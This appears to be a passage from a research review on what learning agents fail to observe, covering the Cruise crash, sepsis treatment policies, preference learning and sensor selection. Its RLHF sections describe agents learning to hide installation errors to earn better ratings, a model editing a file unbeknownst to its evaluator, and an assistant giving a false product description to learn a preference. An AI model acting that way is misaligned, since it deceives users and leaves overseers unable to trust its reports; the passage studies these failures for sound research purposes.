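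Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the US road-safety regulator's summary of its investigation, Cruise stated that a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was on October 2. A car can do that without a better view of the ground beneath it if it stays put whenever it is unsure what it has hit. A stationary car may block traffic, but that is much less harmful than dragging someone. The same reasoning applied to the server, where waiting was best unless a backup was very unlikely. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations.

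Cruise commissioned the analysis, and Exponent acknowledged that it did not have time to evaluate all of the relevant software. Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published version is heavily redacted. The main finding is easier to believe because it is unflattering to Cruise, but outsiders can't check the details because the redactions cover much of how the collision software worked.

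### Learning sepsis treatment from hospital records

In the first three cases, the systems had recorded at least some of the information they needed. But hospital records often leave out what a doctor noticed at the bedside, so an agent that learns from those records never receives it.

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they don't agree on the best doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced an agent that learned a treatment policy from intensive-care records. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a clustering algorithm sorted patients into 750 states, and the agent chose among 25 dose combinations for each state. Each step covered four hours.

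The AI Clinician was a research project, and its developers never used it to treat patients. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues wrote in their reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), that it was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly. This section includes it because researchers have argued in unusual detail about what it could not observe.

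When blood pressure is averaged over four-hour steps, a patient whose pressure collapses and recovers within two hours may look the same as one whose pressure stays slightly low all afternoon. Jeter and colleagues raised this kind of objection in 2019. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and described it as an initial compromise between the available data and the ability to model rapid changes.

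Sun and Tang (2025) tested the objection directly in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays, then converted the actions to compare all the policies on the same test data. They could not try the policies on patients, so they estimated survival under each policy by giving more weight to patients whose doctors had acted as the policy would have.

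On one-hour test data, the estimates were 95.8% for the one-hour policy, 96.3% for two hours, 97.6% for four hours and 93.3% for eight, compared with 94.1% for the doctors. The four-hour estimate was the highest but also the least reliable. After the weighting, it was based on the equivalent of about 26 patients, and the other three on fewer than 50 each. On four-hour test data, the estimates for all four policies were between 94.4% and 94.9%.

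Sun and Tang concluded that one- and two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall. That held with a fixed model of how doctors behave, but the pattern changed when they trained a neural network to model this behavior instead. They also had to leave out stays too short to fill an eight-hour step, and rapid changes may matter most in some of those. Their results are a good reason to try shorter steps, but weak evidence that doing so would save lives.

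**Unrecorded reasons.** Shorter steps can't recover information that nobody wrote down. Suppose a group of patients have identical records, but half of them look much sicker at the bedside. A drug raises survival from 85% to 95% in the healthier half and from 50% to 60% in the sicker half. Doctors can see the difference, so they give the drug to 10% of the healthier patients and 90% of the sicker ones. In the records, 63.5% of treated patients survive, compared with 81.5% of untreated ones. An agent that relies on those figures will learn to withhold the drug, even though it raises survival in both halves.

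Statisticians call this confounding, and it is worse than ordinary aliasing. The agent could do well here by treating all the patients, without telling the two kinds apart. It picks the wrong action because the missing information also influenced the doctors who produced the data. More records of the same kind would make the agent more confident in that wrong action.

Jeter and colleagues published the chart of a patient whose blood pressure stayed around 50 mmHg, below the usual target of 65, for more than ten hours while doctors barely increased the vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues objected, fairly, that this was a single hand-picked case and that the doses plotted beside it came from Jeter and colleagues' own model. They also suggested that external factors probably explained why the doctors had held back. If so, an agent learning from that chart would learn the doctors' dosing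 but not the reason for it.

They also defended their model's fit to the data. When they simulated patients under the doctors' own policy, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in reality. This close match doesn't rule out confounding, because a model of the imaginary drug could reproduce the group's overall survival rate of 72.5% exactly and still get the drug's effect backward.

*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarizes another criticism, that common treatments look bad for the sickest patients because many die whatever the doctors do, while a rare treatment may look good by luck. Komorowski and colleagues had limited the agent to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. Yet in 237 of the 750 states, 5% or fewer of the doctors had chosen the treatment that the agent recommended.

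*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) calculates how strong the influence of unrecorded factors must be before it casts doubt on which policy is best, but the calculation can't show how strong that influence actually is. The paper's sepsis example assumes that unrecorded factors mainly affect the first decision, whether to give antibiotics on arrival, and that doctors follow the recorded measurements afterward.

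Reviewers still raise the same problem in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* says these models assume there are no unmeasured confounders, "which is rarely true", and cites doctors' overall impressions as an example of what goes unrecorded. *Precision medicine in sepsis* notes that lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's advice does not show that following the advice helps. Most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, according to *From Protocols to Phenotypes*.

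*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an AI system's recommendations on the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall, but did significantly worse in complex cases. In a second experiment, 228 physicians each made six complex decisions. Those who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, but would have chosen it only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the advice. Doctors can evidently correct some bad advice, although the experiment doesn't show that missing information made the advice bad.

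Randomized trials can avoid the problem of unrecorded reasons for treatment. A reinforcement learning study called OVISS examined when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, to norepinephrine, the usual one. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned policy added vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. *ABC'S of AI* urges caution because the estimated mortality benefit is larger than earlier trials would suggest.

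A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho is comparing thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* explains that the recommended threshold depends on the strategy a hospital is using at the time, so a doctor's private impression of a patient doesn't affect which strategy applies. The trial doesn't test the learned policy, but it should show whether starting vasopressin earlier saves lives.

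### How often, and would another sensor have helped?

Case reports can explain how a system lost information, but not how often that happens. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told the NTSB they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving. The software may well have dropped the tracks of many other pedestrians without hitting anyone. NHTSA's investigation of Cruise covered 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, but those totals don't show how many involved the loss of information the software needed.

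Case reports also cannot show whether an extra sensor would have prevented the harm. A sensor under the Cruise car might have detected the woman, but a camera was already recording her legs and the software did not use the footage. To find out, designers need to run controlled tests in which they change only the sensors.

Even with detailed logs, people can disagree about what could have happened. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have avoided the woman if it had begun braking as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman treats this as evidence that the car reacted too slowly for a computer. Exponent instead compared the car with a human driver and concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

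## Can people's preferences be learned when part of what they care about is unobserved?

The sepsis agent learned from doctors who could see things that the hospital records left out. A similar mismatch can arise when a system learns its goal from people's judgments. People may base those judgments on something the system doesn't observe, or they may not see some of the system's actions. Either way, the system can learn the wrong goal, and more feedback of the same kind may not correct it.

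### Learning a reward from comparisons

In the examples so far, a designer wrote the reward by hand. That is hard for a task like feeding someone with a spoon. Most people can tell a good attempt from a bad one, but few could write a formula for the difference. Developers can instead show people pairs of attempts and ask which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to tune chatbots, often works this way.

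The usual method relies on the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of attempts A and B by the judge's own standards, then

P(judge prefers B to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability of choosing B is 50% when the attempts are equally good, 73% when B is better by 1, and 95% when B is better by 3. Training adjusts a neural network's estimate of r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An agent then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximize that estimate.

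Only the difference between the two rewards affects the choices, so the choices can't show whether every attempt is worth 5 more than the network estimates. This is harmless because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behavior is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from a proof that this constant is the only thing left undetermined in the ideal case, where everyone observes everything, people choose as the model predicts, and comparisons are unlimited. In that case, the comparisons determine the best policy.

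### When the learner lacks a feature

Suppose a robot carries soup to someone who values a fast delivery at 1 and a spill at −3. Half of the fast deliveries spill and slow ones never do. The learner knows how fast the robot moved but has no information about spills.

The person prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, which is worth 0, 73% of the time if the fast one didn't spill and 12% of the time if it did. The learner finds only that the person prefers fast deliveries in 42.5% of comparisons, which fits a value of −0.3 for speed, although the true value is 1. The error does no harm when the bowl is open, because fast deliveries are worse on average anyway, but it will also make the robot go slowly when the bowl has a lid and there is no reason to.

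Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used simulations to test how badly preference learning can fail. They started with an easy case, in which the learner observed everything the reward depended on. For each of three tasks, they recorded 324 attempts of varying quality by mixing random actions into a skilled policy, then compared every pair, for 52,326 comparisons. They used a predefined "true" reward to choose the winner of each pair, so the labels contained no human error.

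| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with a two-jointed arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones, so the fault lay in the rewards, not the reinforcement learning. In the reaching task, fast rotation happened to coincide with slightly higher reward in the recorded attempts, and the arm learned to fold up and spin. In the feeding task, most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so "farther forward" and "closer to the mouth" meant almost the same thing in the data. The network learned to reward "farther forward", and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

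These are cases of causal confusion, which also affects agents that imitate people. The accuracy figures did not reflect the problem because the test comparisons came from the same kinds of attempts as the training data. An agent that maximizes a learned reward soon reaches situations unlike any in those attempts. Larger datasets helped on only some tasks. Feeding success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set, but scratching success never exceeded 1.3%.

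Tien and colleagues then hid some of the features that the preferences depended on, including how much food had reached the mouth or the floor. Feeding success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. (The 97.3% is well above the 60.3% in the table, probably because this test used a larger reward network, which helped in the feeding task.)

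A robot with the same restricted observations succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward. Evidently it could learn to feed someone without observing the food, as long as its reward during training depended on the food. A designer could therefore try giving the food counts to the reward network only during training, even if the deployed robot can't measure them.

Removing distractors also helped in the reaching task. The reward there depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received joint angles, rotation speeds and the target's coordinates. The arm's performance fell almost linearly as Tien and colleagues left more of these in. Removing distractors did not help with feeding, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The true reward also depends on that position, so the designer can't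 delete it.

Preference learning failed on the scratching task even with more data, a larger network, no distractors and perfect labels. Performance improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues added a computed feature that recorded whether the robot had just completed a scratch. The network already had the forces and positions that define a scratch, but it hadn't learned to combine them.

The reward networks were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units in the basic version. A large modern model might well learn what counts as a scratch, but it would be no better at counting food that its input does not show. Human judges would also make mistakes that the predefined reward did not. When Tien and colleagues simulated judges who mislabeled about 3% of comparisons, the reward networks' accuracy on new comparisons stayed high, but the policies became much worse.

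### Teaching the missing feature

Bobu and colleagues score a robot's representation, φ_R, by combining the error in recovering the human's representation from it with a penalty for size:

alignment = −(total squared error of the best linear formula) − λ · (number of dimensions in φ_R)

The penalty discourages extra features, which could act as distractors, and λ sets how heavily it counts.

A hand-written list of features is compact and easy to inspect, but designers can rarely list everything that people care about. In one comparison that Bobu and colleagues describe, using features that people had taught a robot one at a time produced a third of the error of using raw observations. The advantage disappeared when the learned features were noisy, so a feature list helps only if it is roughly accurate.

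One way to teach a robot a feature is to give it a feature trace, in which a person guides its arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from right above a laptop to well clear of it. Any two positions in the trace can serve as a comparison, so a trace of 20 positions provides 190 comparisons. This is much less work than labeling each position or demonstrating the whole task many times.

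Someone first has to notice that a feature needs teaching. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use variation across demonstrations to find such features. If someone always keeps a cup level but carries it at many different heights, keeping it level clearly matters. Height may not matter, or the person may care about it but not have thought to demonstrate that. The robot says which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. In a simulated tabletop task and a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered people's rewards significantly better with these requests than with random requests or passively collected data.

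A robot can measure this variation only for features it already computes. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) resolves similar doubts by asking people about their preferences, but it also assumes a list of candidate features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) aims to revise the list itself. Its premise is that a correction in words, such as "keep away from the laptop", identifies the feature directly, while a demonstration better conveys how much the feature matters. *Masked IRL* (2025) also combines language with demonstrations, using a single reward model for people with different preferences.

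None of these methods will teach a robot to avoid spilling soup if its sensors don't respond to spills.

### When people can't see what the agent did

Sometimes the agent observes everything relevant but the people judging it do not. For example, someone rating a coding agent's attempt at a task may read only its log. Lang and colleagues assume that such a person forms beliefs about what probably happened and judges the attempt by the average reward under those beliefs. Standard RLHF treats the person as having seen everything, so it learns how good an attempt looks to them, which can differ from how good it is.

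Their main example is an agent whose task is to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The agent can install it normally, install it with an option that discards error messages, or skip the job. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failed one −5, a failed one with the error hidden −6, and skipping 0. The installation works half the time, and a success produces the same log message whether or not the agent was discarding errors. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the person thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it skipped the job. The person therefore values such a log at −0.6 on average.

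| Action | True average | How it looks to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Skip | 0 | −0.6 |

RLHF will teach this agent to hide errors unless the person is more than 83% sure that a log with no error messages means a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if people overestimate its results more than those of the truly best policy and it also looks better to them than that policy does. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything. They call the opposite problem overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value so that people underestimate its results less. Suppose that installing NumPy, a Python package, normally leaves no message when it succeeds. If the person suspects that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent may learn to print a long log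 that the person doesn't want to read.

They prove that at least one of these problems occurs whenever the policy that RLHF favors differs in value from the truly best one, provided that each situation always produces the same observation. The proof rests on a simple identity between averages:

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

If RLHF picks a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse, the gap between apparent and true return must be larger for that policy than for the best one. The chosen policy must therefore lead to more overestimation or less underestimation.

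Lang and colleagues also ran small experiments with a simulated judge, comparing standard RLHF with a version that had an exact model of the judge's beliefs.

| Task and chance of success | What the judge makes of a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with beliefs modeled | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure, 50% skipped | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install normally |
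| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure, 10% skipped | Install normally | Skip | Skip |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success, 10% skipped | Skip | Install normally | Install normally |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success, 90% skipped | Print a long log | Install normally | Install normally |

Standard RLHF chose the wrong action every time, and making the judge more suspicious did not fix this. The agent learned to skip NumPy when the judge took a lack of output as a good sign, and to print long logs when the judge was suspicious of it. In the second CUDA test, the agent attempted an installation that would probably fail, because skipping it would have looked like hiding a failure.

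### Rewards that feedback cannot tell apart

In the first CUDA test, a successful installation looked the same to the judge whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so modeling the judge's beliefs did not help, and more comparisons would not have helped either. Suppose a judge who sees the success message thinks there is an 80% chance of a normal installation and a 20% chance that the agent was discarding errors. The judge's choices then reveal only the weighted average of the two outcomes' values. A value of 10 for both fits the feedback, but so does 5 for a normal installation and 30 for discarding errors, because 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10. An agent that learns the second pair of values will always discard errors.

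Lang and colleagues describe the full set of rewards that fit the feedback. Two rewards fit equally well exactly when, apart from a constant, the difference between their returns averages to zero under the judge's beliefs for every possible observation. In the NumPy example, the only such difference is zero, so the feedback determines the return up to a constant. In such cases, small errors in the modeled beliefs lead to only small errors in the learned return. In other cases, some of the rewards that fit perfectly would produce a worse agent than standard RLHF does. A developer who models the judge's beliefs therefore also needs a cautious way to choose among the rewards that fit.

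*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a person's beliefs about what happened behind a log as a short list of features that the person thinks are present, because nobody assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced the log. The person's rating is the sum of those features, each weighted by how much the person likes or dislikes it.

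In one of their examples, a person rates four pieces of code by their vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, but misses a vulnerability in one of them. The person believes none of the four has a vulnerability, so the ratings contain no information about how much the person dislikes vulnerabilities. Even a reward function that rewards the agent for adding vulnerabilities fits the ratings perfectly.

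Developers can solve the problem by adding a piece of code with a vulnerability that the person does notice. If plain valid code scores 2 and valid code with the noticed vulnerability scores −6, a vulnerability is worth −8. The developers can apply that figure to the vulnerability the person missed, as long as they have some other way to detect it and know that the person overlooked it. Raters don't have to catch every instance of a problem, but developers should make sure that raters recognize some examples of each kind.

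To apply this at scale, Lang and Forré suggest replacing the hand-written feature list with a language model's internal activations. One version of the model would process the full record of what the agent did. A second version would imitate the rater's understanding, perhaps because it is prompted to or because it is an earlier, less capable version. Developers would fit the reward to the second version's activations, then apply it to the first version's. The proposal is untested, and a model prompted to answer like a typical rater may not represent the code internally as a rater would.

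A simpler version may be enough when raters lack data but not expertise. Developers train the reward model on exactly what the raters saw, such as the log, and give it the full record only when it scores the agent. The model then cannot learn to associate a good rating with an error that the rater never saw. Experiments would need to test whether a model trained only on logs scores full records sensibly.

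Experiments with real systems have shown for years that evaluators can misjudge a system's behavior. Lang and Forré recount a 2017 experiment by Amodei and colleagues in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it as if it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. They also cite two 2024 studies of language models. In Denison and colleagues' study, a model edited a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator wrongly concluded that the model had completed a checklist. In Wen and colleagues' study, people with limited time or expertise judged models' answers and programs to be better than they were.

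Those models are now well out of date. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares models before and after tuning with human feedback or similar methods, and uses further reinforcement learning to reduce deception. It studies what models say in conversation, but an agent can also mislead people through actions they never see. A more direct test would train two copies of a current agent on the same tasks, with raters who see the full record for one copy and only the log for the other.

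### Might a helpful assistant limit what people see?

An agent that withholds information may still have learned the right goal. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study an assistant that has the same reward as the person it helps, although only the person knows the reward at first. They say that the assistant interferes with observations if it chooses one action over another that would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the person more information.

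An assistant that shares the person's reward often does best by keeping the person informed. Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time, and the person must decide whether to run an experiment that is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person should not run it and gets 0. With a log, the person runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere with what the person observes if it knows nothing that the person doesn't and the person acts optimally.

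The conclusion changes if the assistant has information it can't communicate. In another example, a person asks for a list of CUDA versions and will pick one to install. Only the assistant has information about which versions are compatible with the person's other software. If it can only remove entries from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones. The person then sees less of what exists but makes a better choice. If the person knows how the assistant filters the list, they also learn which versions are compatible. The assistant doesn't need to filter if it can tell the person this directly, although the proof assumes that messages take no effort to read and that the person understands them.

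The assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose it will later have to choose between a computer with a fast GPU and one with a fast CPU on the person's behalf. The person is currently choosing between two computers with fast CPUs, which would reveal nothing about that preference. The assistant can learn it by making one of them look like it has a fast GPU instead. This is harder to defend than filtering a list, since the person chooses based on a false description. The incentive exists only if the person picks whatever looks best at the moment and has no other way to communicate the preference. Letting the assistant send messages does not remove it.

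Human error can provide another reason to give a person less information. Suppose someone must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary gives only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose by a Bradley-Terry-type formula, so they make more mistakes when less is at stake. With the manual, the person picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the better one is worth only 1, and the average result is 3.86. With the summary, the person values the better setting at its average of 4, picks the wrong one about 2% of the time, and gets an average of 3.93. The gain is under 2% and depends entirely on this model of human error, since someone who never made mistakes would average 4 either way.

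Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. The person knew one attribute of each product, and the assistant knew a second attribute of some of them. When the assistant had no private knowledge, each product it hid lowered the average result. The more it knew, the more products it could usefully hide, until hiding more discarded too much of what the person knew. They did not test this on people.

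An assistant that leaves out incompatible versions to help the user may look much like one that leaves out error messages to earn a better rating. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere with what users see and let users override it. For instance, an assistant could tell the user that it left six incompatible versions out of a list and offer to show them.

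## How can designers choose sensors and features?

In the preference-learning experiments, the feeding robot spilled its food because its learned reward had no information about where the food went. To prevent such failures, designers must choose the right measurements from many candidates, often before anyone knows which ones the decisions depend on. The diagram test can rule out some candidates, but it can't show how much the others would help. To measure this, designers train agents with different observations and compare them, or calculate it from a model of the environment.

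### Training with and without each sensor

An ablation study removes parts of a system and measures what changes. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices*, ran one on a simulated spacecraft that learns to inspect another. The target is a sphere marked with 99 points, and the agent must view each point while the Sun lights it. The agent receives a reward of 0.1 for each new point, a penalty of 1 for a collision and a penalty for using fuel.

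The agent always received its own position and velocity. Hamilton and colleagues tested three additional sensors:

- a counter of the points inspected so far
- the angle of the Sun
- a pointer toward the nearest cluster of uninspected points

They decided against giving the agent a separate input for each of the 99 points because that would have required a larger network and would not have worked on a target with a different pattern of points.

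They trained agents with all eight combinations of the three sensors, doing ten runs per combination that differed only in their random seed. They then tested each policy in 100 episodes. The table shows four of the combinations. Fuel is measured as the total change in speed that the thrusters produced, and the averages leave out the top and bottom quarters of the results.

| Added sensors | Reward | Inspected all 99 points | Fuel (m/s) |
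|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 83% | 13.6 |
| Counter | 3.26 | 4% | 56.3 |
| Sun angle and pointer | 9.32 | 71% | 3.2 |
| All three | 8.98 | 48% | 5.2 |

The ranking of sensors depends on the measure, so a team that picks its measure after seeing the results can justify almost any choice. The agent with no added sensors completed the inspection most often, but it used about four times as much fuel as the agent with the Sun angle and pointer, and on average it inspected only half a point more. The reward in these tests treats 1 m/s of fuel as equal to one missed point, so it favors the agent that used less fuel. An operator looking for a crack that could be anywhere on the hull might prefer the agent with no added sensors.

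Evaluating the sensors one at a time would have been misleading. When Hamilton and colleagues added the Sun angle on its own, the reward fell from 8.00 to 7.55, but when they added it to the pointer, the reward rose from 8.21 to 9.32. The counter was harmful on its own and made the best pair worse. But when they added it to the pointer alone, it halved fuel use and raised the reward from 8.21 to 8.70, while the success rate fell from 58% to 28%.

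Testing every combination reveals these interactions, but the number of training runs grows quickly. With n optional sensors there are 2ⁿ combinations, so three sensors took 80 runs and ten would take 10,240. Shortening the runs would save compute, but the results could be misleading. All three sensors generally sped up learning during the first million steps, but by two million the counter was preventing further progress in some combinations, so researchers who stopped early might have recommended it.

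### Searching for a set and pruning it

In *Observation Space Matters*, Kim and Ha (2020) automated the trial and error that roboticists usually do by hand. Their algorithm needs a simulator, a reward and a list of candidate channels, where a channel is one number in the observation. It returns a recommended set of channels.

1. Train an agent on the raw readings of its joint and motion sensors, typically for 200,000 steps, and record its average reward.
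2. Add a randomly chosen group of related channels, such as contact sensors on the feet, and train a new agent.
3. If the average reward rose, keep the group, then test each channel and delete any that don't help.
4. Go back to step 2 with the best set so far.

Kim and Ha call the test in step 3 the dropout-permutation test. They train another policy while randomly blanking 10% of its inputs, so that it can't depend too heavily on any one channel. Then they replace one channel at a time with random values from its usual range. If the score falls sharply, the policy was using that channel. If the score stays the same or rises, the algorithm deletes the channel.

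One trial of the test used a simulated one-legged hopping robot whose observation included its horizontal position, which had slowed learning considerably. Scrambling that position raised the score from 1,051 to 1,451, so the test correctly marked it for deletion. A policy trained with only 1% of its inputs blanked scored 2,685, but scrambling the position cut this to 983. The test would then have kept the harmful channel because the policy relied on it. The test measures which inputs a particular policy uses, and these may differ from the inputs the task requires.

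The search added the body's linear velocity in 26 of 30 runs on three simulated walking and hopping robots, but it added foot contact sensors in only five. This is surprising because engineers who design walking controllers by hand usually treat contact information as essential. But the simulated ground was flat, so the result doesn't show that a robot on a staircase can do without contact sensors.

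With the chosen sets, the robots learned at least as fast as with the raw sensors or the benchmark's default observations, except on a task called HalfCheetah, where a small set works well and the algorithm tends to add too much. The algorithm also has to train a new agent for every set it tries, and it often chose different sets in repeated runs on the same task.

Pruning can also delete channels that the agent needs. If two thermometers give the same reading, scrambling either one may do little harm, so both may look unnecessary. The algorithm deletes all such channels at once, so the agent could lose both thermometers. Deleting one channel at a time and retesting would avoid this. The test also relies on average scores, so the algorithm could easily delete a smoke detector that matters in only one episode out of 10,000.

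A less demanding approach is to have the agent learn which inputs to ignore as it trains. In *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, Senapati and Hanna (2026) multiply each input by a weight between 0 and 1 that the agent learns along with its policy. They added 40 irrelevant inputs to each of 12 simulated control tasks, and the learned weights brought average performance close to that of an agent that received only the relevant inputs. Nearly all the weights settled close to 0 or 1 on an easier task, but they stayed in between on a harder swimming task, which would leave a designer unsure what to remove. The method makes unnecessary inputs less harmful, but it doesn't reduce the cost of sensors because the agent still needs all of them while it learns.

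### Letting the agent request a distinction

The methods so far need a list of candidates. Keramati and Brunskill start with a few coarse observations and have the agent propose where it needs a finer one. Suppose a tutoring system's log shows many students who solved problem 1. Some of them do well on a harder problem next, while others give up. The algorithm works like this:

1. The agent acts on its current observations and logs what happens.
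2. For each observation, a statistical procedure sorts the logged occasions into two hypothetical groups that differ in what happened next or in the reward.
3. The algorithm relabels the log as if the agent had been able to tell the groups apart, and estimates the best policy for the relabeled log.
4. It scores the split by multiplying the gain in estimated reward by the difference between the new policy and the old one.
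5. If the best score is above a threshold, it asks the designer for a feature that distinguishes the two groups.

Step 4 includes the difference between the policies because a finer log can raise the estimated reward simply by making the estimates more accurate. If both policies give every student the same next problem, the score is zero, however large the apparent gain. A more careful version also divides the gain by its uncertainty, estimated by resampling the log.

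In a small maze, the agent found the best policy after splitting one observation that covered places requiring different moves. In a task where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, Keramati and Brunskill divided the car's position and speed into 64 states and started with two observations. Three splits gave the agent five observations, which were enough for the best policy.

The designer in these experiments was a program that accepted any promising proposal and supplied a matching feature. A real designer would receive two groups of log entries and have to guess what distinguishes the students in them, and there may be no sensor for it. The method also can't detect a difference that leaves no trace in the log. If the tutoring system records only answers and rewards only correct ones, the method will miss frustration that makes a student miserable without changing the answers.

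### Choosing from a fixed list

Raman and colleagues want policies that people can read, so they choose k yes-or-no features from a longer list, such as whether a ball is moving left. Their algorithm also needs a policy that has already learned to act on the full state, along with estimates of its action values. For any two states s and s′, it calculates how much the action values can differ:

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

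A set of features separates two states if at least one feature differs between them. The algorithm looks for the k features that minimize the total D of the pairs of states they don't separate. The features must also separate a minimum share, normally 75%, of the pairs in which the policy acts differently.

In the ring of four positions described earlier, D is 1.9 between an odd and an even position and 0 between two positions of the same parity. The feature "even" separates every odd position from every even one, so D sums to 0 over the pairs it leaves unseparated. The feature "multiple of 3" doesn't separate position 1 from positions 2 and 4, which leaves a total of 3.8, so the algorithm picks "even".

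Choosing from a long list is hard because several features may separate the same pair. Raman and colleagues prove that the selection problem is NP-hard by showing that it includes the maximum coverage problem, in which one must choose k sets that together cover items with the greatest total value. No known method solves every large case quickly, but selection took under ten minutes in all of their tests. One test used the video game Pong, which had 228 candidate features, although only 1,951 distinct combinations of them came up in 200,000 steps.

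**Noisy features.** A learned detector may supply the features and sometimes get them wrong. If it is right with probability δ and its errors are independent, two states that differ on a feature still get different readings with probability

δ² + (1 − δ)²

because both readings must be right or both wrong. The result is 90.5% for a detector with 95% accuracy and 74.5% for one with 85% accuracy. Two features with 85% accuracy that both distinguish the same pair will separate it 93.5% of the time, so a second version of the algorithm takes this kind of backup into account. Counting two wrong readings as a success makes sense only if the detector makes the same mistake every time in a given state, since the policy can then learn to allow for it. No selection method can guarantee good results against the worst possible errors, because wrong readings in a single state can make the two most different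 states look alike.

Raman and colleagues compared their feature-selection algorithm with random selection and two simple ranking methods on five tasks. Each method chose a quarter of the candidate features. With error-free features, the algorithm beat the best alternative by 5% to 159% on four tasks but did poorly in Pong. In a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, the algorithm consistently chose features describing the direction the agent was facing. Both ranking methods left those features out.

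They also tried the algorithm on a dataset of bird photographs with 312 labeled attributes, from which earlier researchers had picked 112 by hand. It picked the same 112, but so did ranking the attributes by how much they varied. This result is therefore little evidence of whether the more complicated method is worth using.

The algorithm is guaranteed to minimize the largest D left unseparated, which is the ε in the loss bound, but only under a constraint that Raman and colleagues dropped in their experiments because it made performance worse. The need for a full-state policy is a bigger limitation. Designers can often train such a policy only in a simulator, so the quality of the selection depends on the simulator's accuracy. A rough policy may be enough, since a briefly trained one led to equally good selections in the grid world.

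Any gap in the reward also carries over to the selected features. If the server agent's reward ignores backups, nothing in the reward will lead the algorithm to select the backup flag.

### How few observations would be enough?

A designer who has a complete model of the environment can sometimes calculate, without training anything, what the agent should observe. In *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024) ask whether an agent can meet a performance target with at most B different observations. They study this problem for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are MDPs whose state the agent doesn't fully observe.

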